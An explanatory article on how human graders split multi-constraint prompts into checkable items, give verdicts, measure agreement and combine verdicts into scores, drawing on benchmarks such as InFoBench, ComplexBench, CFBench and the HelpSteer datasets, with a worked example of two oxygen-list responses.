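# How human graders score and justify language-model responses to prompts with several constraints

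## What a grader is given and what a grader produces

A language model is a program that writes text, called a response, in reply to a written request, called a prompt. Many prompts set several constraints, such as a topic, a length, a layout or a word to avoid. To test how well a model handles such prompts, researchers and AI companies hire people, called graders, to read and judge its responses. Papers also call graders annotators, raters or labellers. Some researchers instead use a second language model, called a machine judge.

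A constraint is one requirement that a prompt places on the response. *WildIFEval* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a summary of a movie review in two paragraphs, the first on the plot and the second on reasons to watch or skip the film. That one sentence contains at least three constraints (the number of paragraphs and the content of each). Lior and colleagues collected 7,523 prompts of this sort from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people try out language models, and counted an average of 3.25 constraints per prompt. They selected prompts that clearly set constraints, so the average for everyday prompts is probably lower.

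Researchers differ on whether the task itself counts as a constraint. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) separates the task, such as writing a summary, from the constraints added to it. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, told their graders to count every directive that applies to the response, including the basic task, and to leave out only supporting material such as background text and worked examples. The wider definition suits human grading better, because a response can obey every added constraint and still fail at the task. Pyatkin and colleagues mention a prompt for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. A model that prioritizes the rule against repeating words may well write a bad recipe.

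For each constraint, the grader gives a verdict, usually yes or no, though some studies also allow "partial". *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks for two grammatical sentences that avoid the letter "e", and the response is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." The verdicts are yes for writing two sentences, no for avoiding "e" ("near", "lone" and "tree" contain it) and yes for grammar.

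An overall score is one number for the whole response. The grader can give it directly, or a researcher can compute it from the verdicts. A justification is the grader's written explanation of a score or a preference. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) call this a "rationale", and the rationales they collected average about 30 words.

A single rating is a score for one response on its own. A paired comparison is a judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better, often with a strength such as "slightly" or "much". A rubric is a written list of criteria or score-level descriptions that graders apply. Agreement is how closely independent graders' judgements of the same item match. Many studies report it as kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance.

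### Constraints a program can check, and constraints that need a reader

Some constraints don't need a human grader. IFEval, an early benchmark (a fixed set of test prompts with a way of scoring the responses), has 25 constraint templates, each of which a short Python function can check. Pyatkin and colleagues added 58 more, including one that requires two statements for every question. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) covers three simpler ones: an exact word count, a keyword that must appear exactly once, and a length of 8 to 12 words. A program checks constraints like these quickly and gives the same answer every time, which is a large part of why they appeal to benchmark builders. Pyatkin and colleagues chose constraints that software can check, and they concede in a footnote that it cannot easily check everything users ask for.

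Someone has to read a response to judge its tone, relevance and faithfulness to a source text. The same is true of some constraints that Wen and colleagues list, such as writing in the style of magical realism or answering as Churchill near the end of the Second World War.

The line between the two groups is not always clear, as two examples from Wen and colleagues show. One prompt asks for ten titles of no more than eight words each. A program can easily count the words, but it first has to find where each title begins and ends, and responses may lay out the titles in many ways. Another instruction is to put all adjectives that express feelings in bold. A program can easily detect bold type but has more difficulty identifying which adjectives express feelings.

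Lee and colleagues sorted the 653 constraints in their benchmark by the kind of judgement each one requires, giving some constraints more than one label. Constraints on numbers, format and vocabulary account for about 24% of the labels. The rest concern required components, content, factual soundness, faithfulness and style. The 24% is only a rough guide to how much code can check, because a program could also handle some of the other constraints, such as a required heading, and would fail on some of the 24%. The figure also comes from prompts that researchers selected for a benchmark. Still, a scoring method that relied on code alone would miss much of what these prompts ask for.

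Researchers often divide the grading between software and people. Wen and colleagues ran a checking script when a prompt's source supplied one, and gave the remaining constraints to 22 human graders. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) used code to check formatting, wording and syntax, and a machine judge to check constraints on meaning and business or legal rules. Two human experts then gave yes-or-no verdicts on 250 responses to test whether the machine judge was reliable. Other studies ask people to judge every constraint, including those that code could check.

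### The oxygen list

One short prompt has both kinds of constraint. It comes from the instructions that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, gave their graders, where it illustrates a large difference in quality between two responses. The prompt asks for an itemized list of four elements, with actions that can increase the emission of oxygen. It then adds: "Item markers must be lower case letters starting from D." (The prompt does write that D as a capital, which is a little unfortunate.)

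The two responses have these items:

| Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|
| d. Planting trees | D. Photosynthesis |
| e. Growing algae | E. Respiration |
| f. Creating green spaces | F. Exercise |
| g. Promoting indoor plants | G. Forestation |

Every item comes with a few lines of explanation. In Response 1 these are brief and sensible: trees release oxygen through photosynthesis, algae in ponds do the same, parks and gardens support more plants, and house plants help indoors. Response 2 is longer and has errors in the middle. Its entry on respiration correctly describes cells consuming oxygen and producing carbon dioxide, but the conclusion that more respiration can increase the oxygen released into the atmosphere is wrong. The entry on exercise repeats the error, with a body that burns more glucose and uses more oxygen also emitting more oxygen. The last entry, on planting forests, is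 fine.

Wang and colleagues supply a reference justification, an example of what a grader might write. They rank Response 1 as much better. Their first reason is that Response 2 starts from the right letter but capitalizes it, although the prompt specified lower-case markers. They add that Response 2 gets its facts about respiration wrong and is not coherent or fluent with regard to the prompt.

The justification has three sentences of explanation and one of ranking, and it leaves out a good deal. The grader doesn't mention, for example, that both responses have four items. They treat the respiration entry as a factual error, although it also breaks the prompt's request for actions that increase oxygen. A reader with only the justification could confidently name one broken constraint but would have to guess at the rest.

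### The HelpSteer collections

The oxygen list belongs to a family of datasets from the chip company NVIDIA, which pays people to grade responses to prompts that mostly come from real users. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) collects ratings of individual responses. Over 95% of its prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users share their conversations. Each prompt has two responses, nearly all of them from language models (people wrote 5.9%). About 1,000 graders in the United States, hired through the contractor Scale AI, rated the responses on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Three graders rated each response, and two more joined when the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. HelpSteer2-Preference, from October 2024, adds paired comparisons of the same responses. Three to five graders compared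 each pair, recording how strong their preference was and writing a reason for it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, March 2025) keeps the same basic design but is much bigger, with 40,476 items, prompts from ShareGPT and the similar WildChat, responses from 17 models, and more than 6,400 graders in 77 countries and regions. It also adds science, programming and 13 languages besides English.

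These are general collections, and their graders judge the quality of a response as a whole. The collections include prompts with several constraints, partly by design. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had a model rate the complexity of each candidate prompt and gave the most complex level double weight in the selection, because real prompts sometimes contain multiple requirements. But many of the other prompts are simple questions.

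The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines rank instruction following first among the criteria, ahead of correctness, formatting and clarity. Formatting that the prompt requests counts as instruction following, and only unrequested formatting falls under the formatting criterion, so the capital letters in the oxygen list are a serious fault by these rules. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues put overall helpfulness first and correctness second. Within correctness, graders consider how well each response fulfils everything the prompt asked before they consider factual accuracy.

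Working conditions affect what a grader can catch. The HelpSteer3-Preference graders could use a search engine to check facts but could not use language models. In longer conversations, they judged only the final response, taking everything before it into account. They also had a list of reasons for setting a task aside, such as personal data in the prompt or a request for medical advice.

The studies introduced so far hand their graders quite different jobs:

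| Study | What the grader sees | What the grader returns |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | The conversation, one response and a checklist of constraints | "Followed" or "not followed" for each constraint, with a brief justification |
| Lee and colleagues | A prompt, one response and a list of constraints | Yes, partial or no for each constraint |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | A prompt and two responses | A, B or a tie on each of five criteria, with a reason for each |
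| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | A prompt and two responses | Five ratings per response, one preference with a strength, and a reason for it |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference | A prompt and two responses | The same, plus a written reason for each helpfulness rating |

Only the first two produce verdicts on individual constraints. The closest equivalent in HelpSteer3-Preference is a checkbox that graders tick when a response misses one or more specific requirements of the prompt. It does not record which ones or how many.

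### What people use the ratings for

Grades can be used to rank models by how many constraints their responses satisfy or how many comparisons they win. Having humans grade that many responses is expensive, which is one reason machine judges have spread. Lior and colleagues compared 14 models on their 7,523 prompts by having the model DeepSeek-V3 answer yes or no for every constraint.

NVIDIA built the HelpSteer collections mainly for a second use, training reward models. A reward model learns from human ratings to predict how good a response is, and developers then train another language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A few thousand human judgements can therefore affect how a model responds to prompts that no grader saw. Ratings and preferences work well for this, but written reasons have been less useful, at least in the one direct test that Wang and colleagues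 ran on HelpSteer2-Preference. They trained some models to write a justification before choosing the better response, and others on only the preferences and their strengths. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the version trained on full justifications scored 88.1, against 92.7 for the best model trained from scratch on preferences.

The third use is to check the machine judges. Lee and colleagues and Wen and colleagues collected human verdicts and measured how often a machine judge agreed with them. Justifications allow a closer check. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) splits the written reasons from HelpSteer3 into single points of criticism and looks for each point in the machine judge's reasoning. Mikhailov and colleagues found that a machine judge can give reasons that fit its choice well even when human graders prefer the other response. All of these checks treat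 the human judgement as correct, so when a grader miscounts a list or overlooks a capital letter, a machine judge that got it right is marked wrong.

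## Splitting a prompt into constraints and judging each one

The main reason to split a prompt into constraints before judging the response is to make graders check each one. A grader who reads the oxygen list for a general impression can easily miss the capital letters, but will almost certainly look at them if asked "Are the item markers lower-case?" The work has five steps, though few graders do all of them. In most studies a researcher, a hired expert or a language model has already written the list of constraints, and the graders only give verdicts.

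1. List the explicit constraints. Whoever writes the list goes through the prompt and notes everything the response must do, contain or avoid. Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM*, checked lists of this sort both for missing constraints and for ones that the prompt never set.
2. Decide which implied constraints count. Surge AI, a data vendor, gives the example of a restaurant manager who asks for a staff schedule. If some employees' religion forbids pork, any competent scheduler would keep them off pork preparation, whether or not the prompt mentions it. The danger in this step is that the list-writer adds personal preferences, so it is safest to include only what the user would clearly miss.
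3. Word each constraint as a question with one answer. "Is each review one sentence long?" works. "Is the review short and positive?" doesn't, because a long, positive review needs two answers. Ferraz and colleagues also wanted each constraint to make sense without the rest of the list.
4. Note which constraints depend on others. A response with no list in it has no item markers, for example, so a question about their case has no sensible answer.
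5. Answer each question from the response and record the evidence. Lee and colleagues had their graders use yes for clear satisfaction, no for a clear violation or omission, and partial only with clear evidence that the response meets part of the constraint. Good writing elsewhere in the response earned no credit.

*INFOBENCH* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) doesn't allow a "partial" verdict, and any deviation, however small, means no. If a prompt asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews and one review runs to two sentences, the verdict is no. The rule is easy to apply consistently, but a response with one overlong review gets the same verdict as a response with ten.

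### The oxygen list, constraint by constraint

The oxygen prompt splits fairly naturally into five constraints, two of which come from the phrase "lower case letters starting from D". The verdicts below use Lee and colleagues' three labels.

| Question | Response 1 | Response 2 | Evidence in Response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the response an itemized list? | yes | yes | Each entry has its own marker |
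| Does the list have exactly four items? | yes | yes | The markers run D, E, F, G |
| Is every item an action that can increase the emission of oxygen? | yes | partial | Planting forests qualifies, but respiration and exercise use oxygen up |
| Are the markers lower-case letters? | yes | no | All four are capitals |
| Do the markers start at the letter D? | yes | yes | The first marker is D |

Response 2 therefore gets three yes, one partial and one no. A careful grader could still disagree with parts of this, starting with the last two rows. In the table, "D" means the letter in either case. The no would stand even if a more literal grader argued that the capital D in the prompt permits a capital, because that would excuse only the first marker, and E, F and G would still be capitals. Another grader might read the whole phrase as a single constraint that only d, e, f, g can satisfy, in which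 case Response 2 would lose its yes for starting at the right letter.

Graders could also disagree about the third row. Photosynthesis does release oxygen, but plants do it, and it is hardly an action a reader could take. So one grader may count two good items out of four and another only one. Both would answer "partial" under Lee and colleagues' rules and "no" under Qin and colleagues' rules.

A grader could also add a sixth, implied constraint, that the explanations be factually correct. Response 2 would fail it because of its mistake about respiration. But that mistake already kept it from getting a full yes in the third row, and it isn't obvious that one error should count twice.

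How finely a prompt is split also affects how good a response looks. If the list-writer had merged "a list" with "four items", and "lower-case" with "starting at D", the same Response 2 would have one yes, one partial and one no, which looks much worse than three yes out of five.

### Who writes the list, and how long it gets

Qin and colleagues' benchmark has 500 prompts and 2,250 questions, split into two sets. The 252 prompts in the Easy Set come from earlier research and have an average of 2.7 questions each. The 248 prompts in the Hard Set are new and average 6.3 questions. For the Hard Set, a subject expert wrote each prompt and its questions, and a second expert checked them. The two continued until they agreed that the prompt sounded natural and that every question was clear and covered only one thing. Qin and colleagues took this approach partly because they were dissatisfied with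 the Easy Set, where one question asks whether a questionnaire is "helpful" for hotel guests. They point out that people struggle to agree on what "helpful" means.

Experts who write a prompt and its list of constraints together can drop or reword any constraint that won't split cleanly, but real users' prompts have to be split as they are. To build WildIFEval, Lior and colleagues took the first message of each conversation in a large Chatbot Arena collection and removed messages that were not in English, asked for code or contained toxic language. They then asked Llama 3.1 405B whether each message set constraints, yes or no, and kept the 10% for which the model gave "yes" the highest probability. They used GPT-4o to split these messages into constraints. Finally, they dropped any prompt with more than eight constraints and thinned out 15 constraints that each appeared in more than 40 prompts.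 The resulting dataset has 24,731 constraints. Because of the cap of eight, its average number of constraints per prompt leaves out the most demanding requests.

Lists of constraints written by a model often need correction. Ferraz and colleagues, whose splitting instructions Lior and colleagues adapted, used GPT-4 to split prompts from ShareGPT and then reviewed 302 of the resulting lists by hand. They corrected or rewrote 42.4% of them, even though they were meant to leave a list alone unless a fault would affect the grading. The newer GPT-4o may well do better, but Lior and colleagues acknowledge that using a model to split prompts can introduce errors.

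An example from Ferraz and colleagues shows how small such an error can be. A user wants other names for a customer support specialist that are "shorter and more interesting". The list of constraints instead requires titles that are "simpler and more compelling". "Shorter" appears only in the task description, which nobody grades, so a long title would pass if it were simple and compelling.

Surge AI's ComplexConstraints, from 2026, is at the other extreme of length, with 1,559 criteria for 75 prompts, or about 21 per prompt, and a range of 15 to 40. The prompts are based on the daily work of professionals such as film producers, teachers and restaurant managers. In one, four members of a film crew have tested positive for COVID, and the user needs a crew memo, a contact-tracing list, a revised shooting schedule and a formal letter to the bond company. The memo must not name anyone who tested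 positive, and the schedule must follow union rules on rest between shifts. This prompt has 33 criteria. Surge AI sells this kind of data and argues that older benchmarks have become too easy, so it has a commercial interest in arguing for long lists, but the prompts do resemble what professionals ask for.

| Source | Prompts | Constraints | Average per prompt | Who wrote the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
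| Qin and colleagues | 500 | 2,250 | 4.5 | Experts, at least for the Hard Set |
| Ferraz and colleagues | 302 | 1,055 | 3.5 | GPT-4, with human correction |
| Lior and colleagues | 7,523 | 24,731 | 3.25 | GPT-4o |
| Surge AI | 75 | 1,559 | 21 | Experts |

A longer list of constraints can come from a more demanding prompt or from finer splitting, so the averages don't measure difficulty. Ferraz and colleagues print two lists, one with eight constraints and one with ten, for the same prompt, which asks for a blog post that answers eleven questions about toasters. The shorter list combines a toaster's lifespan with how often to replace it, and electricity use with wattage. A blog post that covers everything except wattage fails one of the ten constraints on the longer list. On the shorter list, it half-fails one of the eight, and the grader has to decide how to score it.

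Some evidence suggests that people can agree on whether a constraint is well written. In *CIFE* (2025), two professional software developers rated whether constraints for programming tasks covered a single thing, were relevant and were objective. Their agreement was 0.86. They rated only constraints already on the list, so the figure does not cover any that the list-writer missed.

### Constraints that depend on other constraints

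Most lists are written as if their constraints were independent. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) introduces ComplexBench, a benchmark of 1,150 prompts and 5,306 yes-or-no questions built around prompts whose constraints depend on one another. Human writers created the prompts, first in Chinese, by reworking examples from real applications and older benchmarks. Other writers checked each prompt until it was clear, realistic and had at least one reasonable answer.

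Constraints in ComplexBench can combine in three ways. With "And", the response must satisfy all of them at once, as in the oxygen list. With "Chain", it must complete several tasks in order. With "Selection", a condition determines which of several branches applies, and the response only has to meet the constraints on that branch. These structures can also be nested. When the writers made prompts with two branches, the first branch was correct about 70% of the time, so a model could have done well by always choosing it. Wen, Ke and colleagues therefore rewrote conditions until the correct branch was equally likely to be in any position.

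Their rule for scoring is that if the answer to one question is no, the answer to every question that depends on it is also no. Write $r_q$ for the verdict on question $q$ taken alone, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and $\mathrm{Dep}(q)$ for the set of questions that $q$ depends on. The final verdict is then

$$r'_q = r_q \times \prod_{p \in \mathrm{Dep}(q)} r_p$$

so a single 0 among the earlier questions makes the later one 0 as well.

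Their main example is a prompt about the Mona Lisa. The response should first describe the painting within 100 words. If the painting contains an animal, it should go on to describe the animal in detail, in Chinese. If not, it should give the year of creation, then the background, then a brief summary of the painting's impact. There are ten questions:

| Questions | Depend on |
|---|---|
| 1–3. Does the response describe the painting first, accurately and in under 100 words? | nothing |
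| 4. Does it then recognize that there is no animal? | 1 |
| 5–6. Does it give the year next, and is the year right? | 1, 4 |
| 7–8. Does it go on to the background, and is that accurate? | 1, 4, 5 |
| 9–10. Does it end with the impact, and is that accurate? | 1, 4, 5, 7 |

A response that gives the wrong year fails only question 6 and can still get nine yes verdicts. A response that wrongly says the painting contains an animal fails question 4 and therefore questions 5 to 10, so it can get at most three. That seems right, because it has answered a different request. The rule looks harsher when a response leaves out the year but covers the painting's background and impact well. That response gets four, because questions 7 to 10 all depend on question 5, even though graders can judge an account of the painting's impact without the year.

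Wen, Ke and colleagues tested the rule against human judgement. People compared 500 pairs of responses and chose the better one or a tie. Scores from a machine judge matched their choices 61.4% of the time with the rule and 57.4% without it. This difference of about 20 pairs is modest support for the rule.

An alternative is to mark the later questions "not applicable" and leave them out of the count. This would change the score in an example from Lee and colleagues. The prompt asks for an age rating for a violent video game, followed by an explanation of no more than 50 characters with no emotional attitude. The whole response is "R-rated". The graders accepted the rating but gave three no verdicts, for the missing explanation, its length and its tone, although an explanation of zero characters is strictly within the limit. Under a "not applicable" rule, the response would have received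 one no, for the missing explanation.

How often a grader needs any of this depends on the prompts. Wen, Ke and colleagues looked at 600 prompts from a large online chat service, half of them everyday prompts and half from businesses and researchers. The everyday prompts were mostly simple in structure, while conditions and nesting appeared mainly in the professional ones. Surge AI's prompts are professional too. One is for a week's restaurant schedule with 18 constraints on languages, days off, dishwashers and minimum staffing, many of which matter only in combination. A grader can still give 18 separate verdicts, but has to read the whole schedule for most of them.

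### The human verdicts in MCJudgeBench

MCJudgeBench (Lee and colleagues, May 2026) shows people judging constraints without first having to split the prompts themselves. Its 141 prompts come with 653 ready-made constraints from InFoBench and ComplexBench. A small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote one response to each prompt. Lee and colleagues chose a small model because a stronger one would have satisfied nearly every constraint, leaving the graders few failures to find.

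Their eight types of constraint differ in what a grader has to check:

| Type | What the grader checks | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Whether a required section or piece of information is there | 190 |
| Content | Whether the response is the right kind of text, such as a summary or an itinerary | 118 |
| Factuality/rationality | Whether it is correct or plausible, beyond what the prompt supplies | 99 |
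| Faithfulness | Whether it sticks to the material in the prompt | 88 |
| Numeric | Counts and limits | 76 |
| Format | Layout, such as a table or bullet points | 70 |
| Style | Tone, register or persona | 51 |
| Lexicon | Whether particular words or symbols appear | 25 |

(Of the 653 constraints, 64 have more than one label.)

The graders gave 555 yes verdicts, 65 no and 33 partial. Even a small model satisfied 85% of the constraints overall, with 92% on the easiest prompts and 76% on the most complex ones. Three graders independently labelled the same 10% of the prompts, and their agreement was 0.877 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders.

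The kappa of 0.877 is high, but it is based on only ten percent of the prompts, or about 14, with about 65 constraints between them. If the mix of labels is the same as in the whole set, only about ten of those constraints were labeled "no" or "partial". The kappa would then mean that one grader differed from the other two on roughly three constraints, and each further dispute of that kind would lower it by about 0.04. The result is decent evidence that graders recognize a satisfied constraint, but much weaker evidence about "partial", which probably came up only three or four times. Lee and colleagues say that borderline cases of "partial" remain difficult.

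The graders also worked from lists of questions that other people had set in advance, so the kappa measures only how well they agreed on the answers, not whether they would have chosen the same questions. If three graders had each written their own list for the toaster prompt, their lists might have differed.

Agreement on single constraints has been both higher and lower in other studies. In *VCIFBench* (2026), three computing students judged whether responses to tasks about videos satisfied 630 constraints, with a kappa of 0.934. Ferraz and colleagues collected yes-or-no verdicts on 982 constraints from two pools of crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and the kappa between the pools was 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, was 0.61 when the researchers' own verdicts were included as a third set. About 81% of these constraints were satisfied,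 much as in MCJudgeBench, so the mix of labels is unlikely to explain the lower agreement. The crowd workers may have been less careful. Ferraz and colleagues partly blame the constraints, which came from real users and were often vague. Their data can't separate the two explanations.

### Constraints that are hard to judge

Approximate lengths are hard to judge even when graders don't have to count. Ferraz and colleagues showed their graders the number of words and sentences in each response, but a grader still has to decide which lengths qualify as "around 150 words". In that example, splitting the prompt introduced the vagueness. The user had asked for "a 150-word paragraph", which became "around 150 words" in the list, so a 165-word response violates the original request but arguably satisfies the listed constraint. Setting a margin before anyone reads a response, say 10% either way,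 would at least make the graders consistent.

The same problem arises with any rule that a response almost follows. The graders for *Multi-SFT* (2026), a multilingual collection of training data, gave letter grades to whole responses. Some prompts had rules such as including the vowel "e" in every word, and graders disagreed about whether to excuse small lapses. They also disagreed about prompts that broke off in the middle, such as "How many awards did", which some treated as invalid and others tried to interpret.

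Constraints sometimes conflict. In an example from Ferraz and colleagues, a user wants a follow-up email to a client that has "high complexity and burstiness" (a mix of long and short sentences) and is also as brief as possible. A grader can judge each constraint separately and note the conflict, but if two constraints are incompatible, every response will fail at least one, and the fault is the user's. The checks on ComplexBench should have removed prompts like that. Lior and colleagues, who kept real users' prompts, found that some of those with the most constraints were attempts to trick a model into saying things it shouldn't. A model that sensibly refuses such a prompt would fail most of its constraints.

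A response can also satisfy the wording of a constraint but not its intent. For the user who found "support ninja" too infantile, the list rules out only that title. "Support samurai" would pass, though the user would presumably dislike it too. The list-writer could have prevented this in the second step of the procedure by adding that no title should sound childish.

Double-barrelled questions are common even in lists that experts have checked. One prompt in MCJudgeBench asks for a floor plan drawn in text characters, and a single question covers whether the plan has two bedrooms, two bathrooms, a living room and a kitchen. The graders answered no, but that verdict doesn't identify which room was missing. Four separate questions would identify it but would also give the rooms four times the weight in any average. Ferraz and colleagues compromised by splitting a constraint only when its parts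 were unrelated.

Finally, graders can't check some constraints just by reading the response. Users in Ferraz and colleagues' study wanted sources with legitimate web addresses and text that would pass AI-detection tools. Some WildIFEval prompts require knowledge of Dungeons & Dragons spells or an exam syllabus. Ferraz and colleagues encouraged graders to do quick web searches. Their guidelines include an essay that had to show familiarity with Taiwan's issues but stated that the United States recognizes Taiwan as a sovereign state. The sample answer for that constraint is "no", with a link to a news report. Lee and colleagues' graders were to use only the prompt, the response and the constraint, which must have been awkward for the 99 labels that concern facts beyond the prompt. Neither study offered "cannot tell" as an answer, so a grader who didn't know had to guess.

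## Turning verdicts into an overall score

Response 2 of the oxygen list received three yes verdicts, one partial and one no. To compare it with other responses, a researcher needs to combine these verdicts into a single number. There are several rules for doing this, and they give Response 2 scores from 0 to 0.7 out of 1.

### The scoring rules

The strictest rule is the all-or-nothing score, which is 1 if the response satisfies every constraint and 0 otherwise. Write $r_{ij}$ for the verdict on constraint $j$ of prompt $i$ (1 for yes, 0 for no), $m_i$ for the number of constraints on prompt $i$, and $N$ for the number of prompts. The average all-or-nothing score is then

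$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{m_i} r_{ij}$$

All-or-nothing scoring suits a user who can't use the response unless it meets every constraint, for example because another program has to read it. But a response that misses one constraint gets the same 0 as one that misses all of them.

The satisfaction rate is the share of constraints that a response satisfies. There are two ways to average it over many prompts. Qin and colleagues, who call their version the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio (DRFR), pool the constraints of all the prompts:

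$$\text{DRFR} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} r_{ij}}{\sum_i m_i}$$

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CFBench*, work out a rate for each prompt first and then take the mean:

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i} r_{ij}$$

CSR stands for Constraint Satisfaction Rate. CFBench is a benchmark of 1,000 Chinese prompts with an average of 4.24 constraints each. For a single prompt, the two formulas give the same number. Over many prompts, pooling the constraints gives a prompt with ten constraints five times the weight of a prompt with two.

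If graders can answer "partial", that answer needs a point value. Half a point is the obvious choice, though it is only a convention. When a constraint applies to every item in a list, the score can instead be the share of items that meet it. If one of the ten hotel reviews is too long, the length constraint scores 0 under Qin and colleagues' strict rule, 0.5 with half credit and 0.9 by share.

All of these rules count every constraint equally, so minor criteria can together outweigh an essential one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. A response that gets the capital wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing scores higher than one that correctly answers Paris. Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem. In a second example, a response earns credit three times for the same recommendation and outscores a more informative response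 that covers both benefits and drawbacks.

The usual remedy is a weighted sum. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) gives the general form for one response with $K$ yes-or-no criteria:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k r_k, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

With $w_k = 1/K$, this is again the satisfaction rate, which machine judges typically use. Low-confidence verdicts therefore count as much as high-confidence ones.

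In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI-built financial spreadsheets, finance experts set each criterion's weight by judgement. When all 129 criteria apply, the weights range from 0.08% of the score for the right file extension to 10.36% for an accurate final calculation.

Weights can be negative too. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) gives an example in which two positive criteria, with weights of 10 and 5, score 4 and 2, for 50 out of a possible 60 points. Penalties then subtract 30 points, leaving 20, or 33.3%.

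Zhang and colleagues use priorities instead. They mark each constraint as primary or secondary, with an average of 1.84 primary constraints per prompt. A response that fails any primary constraint fails the prompt. If it satisfies them all, its score depends on $A$, the share of secondary constraints it satisfies:

$$\text{score} = 0.5 + 0.5A$$

The response passes if its score is above 0.8, which means satisfying more than 60% of the secondary constraints. Zhang and colleagues based the threshold on feedback about how much users will tolerate. The Priority Satisfaction Rate (PSR) is the share of prompts passed.

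One example prompt asks for an introduction to the first two Llama models. The content is the primary constraint, and the numbering, word limit and sentence limit are secondary. A response that breaks only one of the limits scores 0.83 and passes, while a response that gets the content wrong but meets all three secondary constraints fails. Both have the same satisfaction rate, because each satisfies three of the four constraints.

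### Direct ratings, and scores for the oxygen list

A grader can also skip the verdicts and rate the whole response from 1 to 5, usually following a written description of each level. The table paraphrases the overall scale that Qin and colleagues used and two of the five scales that Wang and colleagues wrote for HelpSteer3-Preference.

| Rating | Qin and colleagues, overall quality | HelpSteer3-Preference, correctness | HelpSteer3-Preference, helpfulness |
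|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Entirely accurate, detailed and in line with the request | Nothing necessary is missing, nothing is false | Fully in the spirit of the request, with nothing superfluous |
| 4 | Mostly accurate and complete, with slight errors or omissions | A little is missing, but nothing misleads | Mostly what the user wanted |
| 3 | Related to the question, but lacks critical details or has inaccuracies | Correct and incorrect information mixed | Misses the overall goal in some way |
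| 2 | Barely relevant, mostly wrong or confusing | Mostly wrong or incomplete | Mostly misses the point, but usable in a small way |
| 1 | Irrelevant, with no grasp of the task | Completely wrong, or the task not attempted | Of no use |

The definition of a score level sometimes determines the rating. In HelpSteer3-Preference, a response with misleading information can't get a 4 for correctness, so Response 2 can get at most a 3 because of its mistake about respiration. A 3 also seems right on Qin and colleagues' scale, though a grader who thinks planting forests is the only proper action on the list could defend a 2.

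These are the scores for Response 2 under each rule. For the weighted score and the priority rule, the main constraint is that every item must be an action that can increase oxygen emissions.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | At least one constraint fails | 0 |
| Satisfaction rate, partial counts as no | 3 ÷ 5 | 0.6 |
| Satisfaction rate, partial counts as half | 3.5 ÷ 5 | 0.7 |
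| Weighted, main constraint counts three times, half credit | (3 + 1.5) ÷ 7 | 0.64 |
| CFBench priorities, main constraint is primary | The primary constraint is not fully met | 0 |
| Direct rating | The grader's judgement | 3 out of 5, perhaps 2 |

The priority rule is the most sensitive to a single changed verdict here. If a lenient grader accepts all four actions and changes the partial to a yes, Response 2 satisfies its only primary constraint and three of its four secondary ones. It then scores 0.875 and passes despite the capital letters. The same change would raise the strict satisfaction rate only from 0.6 to 0.8.

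### How the rule can change a result

Suppose Model A satisfies 9 of 10 constraints on one prompt and 1 of 2 on another, while Model B satisfies 6 of 10 on the first and 2 of 2 on the second.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate | 10 ÷ 12 = 0.83 | 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67 |
| Mean per prompt | (0.9 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.70 | (0.6 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.80 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0.5 |

Model A wins on the pooled rate, and Model B wins on the other two.

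The weighting can also change the ranking in real results. Qin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge six models on their whole benchmark. By pooled rate, Claude 2.1 (86.4%) ranked ahead of Gemini Pro (85.6%) and Llama 2 70B (84.4%). The pooled rate gives more weight to the Hard Set, which has about half of the prompts but 69% of the constraints, and Claude 2.1 was the only model that did better on that set than on the Easy Set. If the two sets were weighted by their number of prompts instead, Claude 2.1 would get 85.4%, behind Gemini Pro (86.1%) and Llama 2 70B (85.9%).

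All-or-nothing scores can also change how models rank. The results below are for the 500 harder prompts in CFBench. GPT-4o judged the responses, including its own. The 2024 models are long out of date, but the arithmetic would be the same for newer ones.

| Model | Mean satisfaction rate | All-or-nothing | Priority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 43.8% | 58.2% |
| o1-preview | 81.4% | 46.2% | 59.2% |
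| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 79.1% | 34.2% | 53.0% |
| GLM-4-0520 | 78.5% | 37.2% | 53.6% |

GPT-4o has a slightly higher satisfaction rate than o1-preview, but o1-preview gave a perfect response to 12 more prompts, presumably because its failures were concentrated in fewer responses. The same goes for GLM-4 and Qwen2. These gaps are small and might well have disappeared with a different judge.

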